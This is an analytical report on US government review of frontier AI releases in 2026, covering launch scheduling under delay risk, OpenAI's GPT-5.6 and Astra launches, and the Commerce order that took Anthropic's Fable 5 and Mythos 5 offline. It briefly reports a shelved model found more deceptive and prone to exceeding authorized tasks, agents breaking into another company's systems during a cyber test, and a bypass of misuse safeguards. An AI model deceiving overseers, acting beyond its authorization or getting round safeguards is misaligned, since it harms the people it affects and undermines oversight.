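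House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced a bipartisan bill in April to address the backlog. It would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews. The regulations already set nearly the same deadline, so the bill's reporting and audit provisions would probably matter more than the deadline.

A license usually lasts four years, but it covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. The licensing process does have one advantage over the framework, because BIS must tell an applicant the legal basis for an intended denial and, as far as security permits, its specific reasons. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial.

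### A release calendar

Suppose a lab wants to release a covered model to the public on March 2, 2027. It plans to give the government the full 30 days and assumes that trusted partners will then have exclusive access for 14 days. The government must therefore get the model by January 17, and the partners must get it on February 16.

January 17 is a Sunday and the following Monday is a federal holiday, so the lab should deliver the model by Friday, January 15. It also needs to know by then that the model is covered. If the NSA takes two weeks to run its benchmark (a guess, since the order sets no limit), the lab must have a testable version ready by January 1. If it wants a BIS advisory opinion before it submits the model, it should ask by mid-December. To launch in March, the lab therefore has to make decisions before Christmas, when the model may still be in training.

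Even this schedule assumes that nobody objects. As an invented example, suppose the lab thinks there is a 60% chance of no further delay, a 30% chance of 14 more days and a 10% chance of 60 more days. Suppose it also expects rivals to match the model on June 30, which would give it a 120-day lead from the planned launch.

| Further delay | Chance | Public launch | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
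| None | 60% | March 2 | 120 days |
| 14 days | 30% | March 16 | 106 days |
| 60 days | 10% | May 1 | 60 days |

The mean delay is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.1 × 60, or 10.2 days, which is less than a tenth of the lab's lead. But there is a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, which would take up half the lead.

### Why the mean is not enough

The mean is the right number to use when costs grow steadily with each day of delay. If each day costs the lab $5 million in sales, the expected loss is $51 million, which the lab can compare with the cost of avoiding the delay.

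The mean delay is a poor basis for choosing a date. If the lab added it to the schedule, it would promise customers March 12, but it would meet that date only if there were no further delay. The chance of that is 60%, and the extra ten days don't improve it. Promising March 16 instead raises the chance of being on time to 90%. To be certain, the lab would have to promise May 1, giving up 46 more days of certain sales to avoid a 10% risk of being late. Most labs would reasonably choose March 16 and prepare for the long delay in some other way.

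The mean delay also doesn't reflect losses that happen all at once. Suppose customers have signed contracts worth $200 million and can cancel if the model is more than 30 days late. The mean delay of 10.2 days is within that limit, but the lab faces a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, which would let every customer cancel. A large lab could absorb that loss, while a smaller one that had borrowed against the contracts might not survive it.

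A long delay also becomes more likely over several launches. If a lab has three covered releases in a year, each with a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, the chance of at least one such delay is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This assumes the launches are independent, which may be too optimistic, because a lab that has angered officials once may face worse odds the next time.

Both June interventions were closer to the middle row of the table. Anthropic's lasted 18 days. OpenAI's lasted about 12, counting from the limited release to the report that the government had cleared a broad release. Two cases are little evidence of how long the slowest reviews could take. The table's 60-day review is roughly as long as the average license review in 2025, and a 180-day review would outlast the lab's entire lead.

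A delay hurts a lab most when it applies to that lab alone. If the government holds every lab's new models for 60 days, rivals' launches slip too, and a lab that was ahead keeps its lead.

### What a lab can prepare

The obvious precaution is to submit earlier. If the lab submits its model on December 18 instead of January 17, it gains 30 days of slack, enough to absorb the 14-day delay and half of the 60-day one. But the model has to be ready a month sooner. If the lab submits an unfinished version and keeps improving it, people may question whether the government has tested the product that customers will get. If it instead finishes the model and then holds it, it gives up some of its lead over competitors to reduce the risk of losing more.

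Labs can do some preparation before a model is finished. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers start assessing their models' cyber capabilities themselves and obtain security clearances for the staff who will deal with classified evaluations. Without cleared staff, a lab might be unable to discuss the most important results. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, another law firm, Cooley, advises setting up an internal group to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of taking part, and preparing protections for intellectual property. These steps cost some salaries and lawyers' fees, which is very little compared with the cost of losing a month.

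Releasing a model in stages limits the disruption from a late objection. The lab starts with trusted partners, adds a few large customers and opens the model to everyone last. If officials object at the second stage, the delay affects a few hundred companies instead of millions of people. But the lab gives up early revenue, and customers left waiting may sign with a rival. Staging also gives no legal protection, because giving access to a partner's foreign employees can raise the same export questions as giving it to the public.

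An older model makes a good fallback because an "is informed" letter applies to the items it names, so the previous flagship would normally stay available. The lab has to reserve enough servers to bring the old model back at full scale, although it would rather use them for the new one. Customers have to test their software with both versions. A company that has spent six weeks tuning an automated system to the new model may find that the old one no longer works in it, so the lab should rehearse the switch in advance.

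Nationality checks are the most unpleasant item on the list. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone in June, which shows how important it is to be able to tell users apart. The deemed-export rule depends on a user's nationality, and an internet address only indicates roughly where the user is. A location filter would let through a French engineer in Boston, even though the rule could apply to them. Checking nationality requires collecting identity documents, which costs money, drives some users away and creates a store of passport scans that would attract thieves.

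A lab can reduce this burden by checking only some accounts. It makes sense to start with business customers, because they already know who their employees are. The licensing rules make this a little easier, since a license to release technology to a company also covers the company's regular foreign employees at the approved sites, unless BIS adds a condition limiting this. A lab with a verified group of customers could keep serving them during a restriction while it decided what to do about everyone else. It would still need to check its own staff, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals.

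Contracts should let the lab suspend a model, replace it with an older one or move the launch date when the government intervenes. Many standard clauses excuse a supplier only when the law prevents it from delivering. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request, and a customer could argue that a company that agrees to a request has chosen not to deliver. A careful contract would therefore cover requests as well as orders, and specify who gets a refund and after how many days a customer may cancel.

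An AI lab that promises its customers a launch window of several weeks, rather than a date, would be doing much the same as exporters of controlled technology. 85% of the firms CSIS surveyed now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. Customers will want something in return for accepting a window, such as a lower price or a right to cancel.

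## What happened to each major model released since June 2026

The two clear government restrictions on a release came in June 2026. On June 12 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Since then OpenAI has released two flagship models that are much better at hacking, and it put the second into its main products on a single day.

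Reviews may have become painless for labs, but the later releases are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because labs talk to officials in private and have also delayed models for their own reasons.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-5.5, straight to developers and paying ChatGPT users on April 23, according to Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), but it did not do the same with GPT-5.6. On June 24, Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to start with a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

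The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Both offices reportedly also wanted access to the model, and OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

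The preview began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the officials' request, OpenAI started with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service.

OpenAI's wording is milder than Altman's. Approving each customer would let officials keep one out, whereas seeing the company's list would only tell them who had the model. Altman's version reached the public secondhand, and OpenAI had good reason to be tactful in its public statement. Perhaps OpenAI proposed names and officials could object to them. Neither account mentions a customer that officials turned away.

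OpenAI objected to the arrangement. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI complied as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

The preview covered all three GPT-5.6 models. Sol was the flagship, Terra was mid-priced, and Luna was the cheapest, at a fifth of Sol's price. OpenAI doesn't say whether officials asked for all three or the company preferred to launch them together. In either case, government review of a flagship may also delay a lab's cheaper models.

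OpenAI had also rated Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The company uses this published framework to decide what safeguards a model needs. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack on its own. Officials still asked for a limited release, so a rating below a company's own top threshold does not rule out such a request.

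OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, the day after Axios reported that the administration had cleared the release. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave the time as 10 a.m. Pacific. On July 10, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that all three models were available in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API.

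The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as OpenAI expected. But OpenAI could not have worked out that length from any rule, because the framework was not finished until August. Both the request and the clearance were case-by-case decisions. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any test result that would end the preview.

### The July reports on who chooses the first customers

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to decide which companies and organizations could use the newest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, the labs had made those decisions themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran Daybreak, a similar program for cyber defenders.

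CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a program the White House had launched that week to work with companies to find and fix security flaws. A person familiar with the matter said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies get new models. CNBC also reported, citing one source, that future launches to partners would need explicit government approval.

A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The official called all testing and meetings voluntary and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

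The official was partly denying something CNBC's sources hadn't claimed. They described who gets a model first, not whether a lab may release it. But the "scope" of a release would normally include the choice of customers, so the two accounts conflict on that point. This may be because the official was describing the rules and the sources were describing the practice. Altman's remark in June supports the sources, at least for one preview. The executive order falls between the two accounts, since it lets a developer help choose the trusted partners, which implies that officials choose them too.

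Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, both summarize CNBC's article without independently confirming it. Constantin writes that the partner lists "now require government approval", but CNBC reported only one person's account of what would happen in the future.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), organizations apply for access to Daybreak, and individuals verify their identity with the company. This September description doesn't mention government approval, but officials could still be checking privately who gets access.

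### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. A lab can read this threshold and plan around it, unlike the NSA's classified one.

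OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would test the model with "relevant government agencies". On September 1, the company confirmed the Critical rating. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the US government was among the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities.

Astra launched two days later. *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that only Daybreak customers could use it at first, and that OpenAI planned to bring it to ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface over the following days. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes a launch that began with businesses.

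Even the general release withheld most of the capabilities that had earned Astra its rating. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

The government clearly had access to Astra before most customers did, but the result of that access is much less clear. OpenAI's posts of August 7, September 1 and September 3 don't give the date the government's access began or mention any request from officials. The September 3 post, *Safety overview* (2026), doesn't mention a government review at all. The system card does describe tests by outsiders, including the security firm Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute.

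The government could have fully reviewed Astra without delaying its launch, and nobody outside would have noticed. OpenAI launched the model 27 days after promising to work with government agencies, and the executive order allows officials up to 30 days with a model. If officials received Astra in early August, they could have had it for nearly that long while OpenAI was still building safeguards.

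### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Both went into ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface at once, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. It has not been established whether US officials tested the models before release or made any requests.

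Sol's Critical cyber rating is more surprising than Astra's because Sol is the cheaper model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new Sol as its model for everyday work, and it costs less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in June. GPT-6 Sol came out on September 22 with a lower cyber rating, so the Critical level spread from OpenAI's flagship to its everyday model in about eleven weeks. If the NSA's threshold is fixed and near OpenAI's, it probably covers mid-priced models already.

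GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's tests. The institute gave each model 12 attempts to break into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that officials had asked OpenAI to hold back, failed every time.

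The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The versions customers get are harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials may have cared more about those safeguards than about raw ability, in which case they were not inconsistent.

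### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to organizations it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says the two models are closely related and that the full cyber capability is available only through Project Glasswing. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November. A November 11 brief from the research group Epoch AI dates the release of Fable 5.2 to November 9.

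CAISI could have tested all four models under its agreement with Anthropic. It is unclear whether it did, or whether anyone in government asked Anthropic to change its plans. After the June order, Anthropic had an obvious reason to talk to officials early.

Google's Gemini 4 was on the market by early December. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and xAI give CAISI access to frontier models before release under their May 5 agreements. The government has therefore probably done some testing of Gemini 4 and xAI's newer models, but the agreements don't show whether or when it tested a particular model. Google limits Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to vetted defenders, which Futurum Group presents as the company's own decision.

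Meta's situation is the least clear. It is not one of the five companies with the CAISI agreements announced in 2024 and May 2026, though it may have signed one since. Forlini reported that Meta attended the August 4 briefing, so it knows something about the framework. If Meta publishes a model's weights, the reported exemption for open models would apply; otherwise, Meta would be in the same position as OpenAI.

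### Delays that companies chose

The companies involved said that three of the longest delays since June were their own decisions, so a late model is not necessarily under government review.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of GPT-6 Astra's, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. It used the pause to make its own systems more secure. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra further because the model might be rated Critical under the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this slowdown. OpenAI had published that requirement in advance, so an outsider who knew Astra's test results could have predicted the delay.

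OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The executive order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model could pass a government review easily and still fail alignment tests.

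Anthropic's delay is ongoing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to selected partners or to the government.

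These explanations deserve some suspicion because the companies would rather look careful than obedient. A lab might also tighten its standards because it expects officials to object otherwise. But the stated reason for each of the three delays concerned the company's own tests or safeguards, whereas OpenAI openly attributed the GPT-5.6 preview to the government.

Counting Astra's delay as government delay would overstate how long officials take to review a model. But officials could also examine a model during a company's own pause, so excluding all of that time could understate how long review takes.

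### The releases side by side

"Not established" in this table leaves both possibilities open. Officials may have tested the model or made a request, or they may not have.

| Model | Government access before general release | Limited release | General release | What the government asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI agreement since 2024; dates of any test not established | Not established | Before June 12; offline from June 12; restriction lifted June 30 | Imposed export controls | *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* |
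| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Officials saw the plans and capabilities before June 26 | June 26 | July 9 | Start with trusted partners | OpenAI; Stan; *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not established | September 1 (Mythos 5.1) | September 1 (Fable 5.1) | Not established | *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, as one of the first testers; start date not established | September 3 | Planned for the days after September 3 | Not established | Fortune; Deutscher |
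| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Not established | Not established | November 9 (Fable 5.2) | Not established | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Not established | Not established | November 17 | Not established | Rojas |
| Gemini 4 | CAISI agreement since May 5; dates of any test not established | Not established | By early December | Not established | HPCwire |
| xAI's flagship | CAISI agreement since May 5; dates of any test not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | HPCwire |
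| Meta's flagship | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Forlini, on the August briefing only |

### What so few cases can show

OpenAI and Anthropic have made four flagship launches since the White House completed the framework in August. If officials asked for no changes to any of them, which may not be true, that is some evidence against a 50% chance of intervention at each launch, but it could easily happen with a 30% chance. If officials intervened at random, four launches in a row would go unchanged about 6% of the time at the 50% rate (0.5⁴) and about 24% of the time at the 30% rate (0.7⁴).

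The order of events is a little more informative. The two companies have made six such launches since June, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one, and the known interventions affected the first two. If two of the six launches were picked at random, they would be the first two only once in 15 times. Something probably changed after June, although it's easy to find patterns like this in hindsight.

The framework is the most obvious explanation for the change. By August officials had a process, as OpenAI had asked, and no longer needed to improvise. Political pressure may also have helped. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with the American ones. CNBC reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, responded that "this is how you lose the AI race" and warned against getting bogged down in rules. If that pressure explains the change,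 a serious cyberattack could quickly reverse it.

It is also possible that the labs changed more than the government did. Astra's September launch closely resembled the one officials had requested for GPT-5.6 in June. A small group of defenders got the model first, the US government was among the testers, and the public version came later with most of its hacking ability held back. Officials don't need to ask for what a company already plans to do. A lab that followed Astra's timing but skipped those steps might get a very different response from officials.

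Much more could happen in private talks without the public knowing. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because Altman's message to staff leaked and OpenAI chose to mention the request in its announcement. If officials had raised their concerns a month earlier, before OpenAI had told anyone a date, the company could have delayed the launch by two weeks and outsiders would have thought it was on schedule. Officials could also ask a lab to strengthen a filter or drop a customer without changing the release date.

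Labs have a reason to settle things this way. In May, sources at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). A company that wants to stay on good terms with officials will not publish every request they make, and publishing results from a classified benchmark may be illegal.

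A better record would need only a few facts about each launch, such as when the government received the model, when it finished its review and whether the company changed anything as a result. Without them, a newcomer can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was released smoothly because officials had no objections or because OpenAI had spent the autumn answering their objections. OpenAI already publishes comparable details about private testers in its system cards.

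## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Fable 5 was public for less than four days in June before Anthropic switched it off to comply with a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and told officials the launch date. The case shows how little a lab could know in advance even when it was talking to the government.

### From launch to shutdown

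Anthropic released both models on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also told the government the planned date several times, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the launch, according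 to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The difference matters because a lab can later point to an approval but not to silence. Neither account mentions a written approval.

That week, Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told it about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, Axios reported.

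An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. Anthropic left them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter took effect immediately, and by the Anthropic source's chronology, it came almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline had passed. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), instead treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter.

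### Why Americans lost access too

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). It warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not order a shutdown. Its legal basis was a 2018 export control law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers a model that people only use over the internet.

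The order restricted access by both location and nationality. It barred access for an American working in Paris because of the location, and for a Canadian nurse in Chicago because of her nationality. An American in Chicago could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish Americans from foreign nationals in real time. Because the order also carried penalties and allowed no grace period, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

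Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models online for a few customers, such as a federal agency that already checks its employees' citizenship. But it would have had to sort customers on a Friday evening, with a criminal penalty for each mistake. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. This must have been awkward, since the company then needed its staff to study the bypass and build a fix. The foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks.

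### What the two sides said

Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The complaint still seems fair, because Lutnick did not explain what had prompted that fear. Anthropic said that by the evening of the shutdown it had received only verbal evidence.

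Anthropic also argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. It wrote that recalling a model for such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses.

David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, gave the administration's reply the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quoted Sacks as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

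Publicly, Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs. If so, Amazon's warning was not really an argument for restricting Anthropic alone.

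Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. These accounts may be closer than they sound. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. A company that thinks a problem is small can offer to look into it while declining to take its product off the market, and an official who wanted the product withdrawn that day would call that a refusal. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked.

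The evidence on capability mostly favors Anthropic. Anthropic says that in its own later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Outsiders reached similar views. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

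A White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which retells a Politico report. Such verification would show that the bypass worked, which Anthropic doesn't deny, but not that it gave anyone a new ability.

The officials' better argument was that worse bypasses might follow. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the bypass mattered because it showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and Anthropic itself described the model behind them as better at hacking than nearly all human experts. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon finding convinced officials that more serious bypasses were close. Anthropic had conceded that somebody would probably find a broad bypass eventually.

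The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic was right that this bypass did little harm, and officials could still reasonably worry about the next one. But they had just as much reason to worry on June 8, when they had tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, let the launch go ahead.

### The suspicion about Chinese access

The bypass also doesn't easily explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was used by approved defenders. Officials may have named the two models because both use the same underlying model, but they had also been unhappy for weeks about who was getting access to Mythos.

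Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point. A source close to the company says Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

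Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said the controls came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Still, this explanation fits the letter's language about foreign military intelligence much better than the bypass does. If it is correct, Anthropic spent Friday afternoon arguing about only one of the government's reasons.

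### Did the Pentagon dispute influence the order?

Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out early in the year over the military's use of the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, the first American company to receive that designation.

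Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that some people in the industry saw the June order as more of the same punishment. The timing and tone of officials' comments supported that view. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the letter, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that "every passing day" proved it right. Officials also complained to Axios that the company had enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

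The strongest evidence of hostility came later. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Even Lin's ruling is only indirect evidence about June, because it shows that some officials outside the Commerce Department had punished the company once.

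Sacks denied any link, and a White House official called the Pentagon fight "completely unrelated". Officials would be expected to deny a link either way, so the sequence of events is better evidence for their side. Relations had been improving since April, when Anthropic coordinated the release of Mythos Preview with national security agencies. The administration then approved the list of 111 organizations, which would be odd if it wanted to cripple the company. The June order also followed a specific warning from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Commerce lifted it within three weeks while the Pentagon kept fighting in court. Two weeks after the order, the government slowed a release by OpenAI, which had no such dispute.

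Another, simpler explanation for why Anthropic was the first target is that it had spent the spring warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps making its product sound like a weapon in its press releases, a government will eventually believe it.

The old dispute probably did not cause the order, but it may well have made the government less patient. Sources on the administration's side repeatedly described the problem as one of trust and manners, and one said the solution might be an "attitude fix". A company that officials liked might have been given a week to respond instead of 90 minutes. OpenAI's gentler treatment doesn't prove this, because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, so they never had to decide how to handle a refusal.

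### Mythos 5 came back first

Negotiations began that weekend. Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, represented the government on Saturday's calls, while Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Technical staff flew to Washington. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that they had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16, but then resumed, and that Amodei's "hands-off role" helped reduce friction.

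On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to certain organizations without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A bank on the list, for example, could let its security team use the model without checking anyone's nationality.

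Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could control its risk by choosing its users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of users at any time. In his letter, he calls the two models "Covered Models". The term is unrelated to the NSA's definition of a covered frontier model. The NSA's benchmark was not due until August.

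Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 did not immediately return to everyone who had been using it. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access for its other American and international partners. By then no license requirement remained, so the company was consulting officials about customers it could legally have served.

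### What ended the restriction

The main technical change in the settlement was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it with the government's help. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts ordinary programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging.

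According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards the department had treated as inadequate.

Press accounts during the talks said officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass. They accepted a very good defense against one technique, which does little to prevent the broader bypass they seem to have feared. Anthropic's continuing commitments probably mattered more. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Lutnick's June 30 letter lists them. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

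Anthropic's announcement describes what this will involve:

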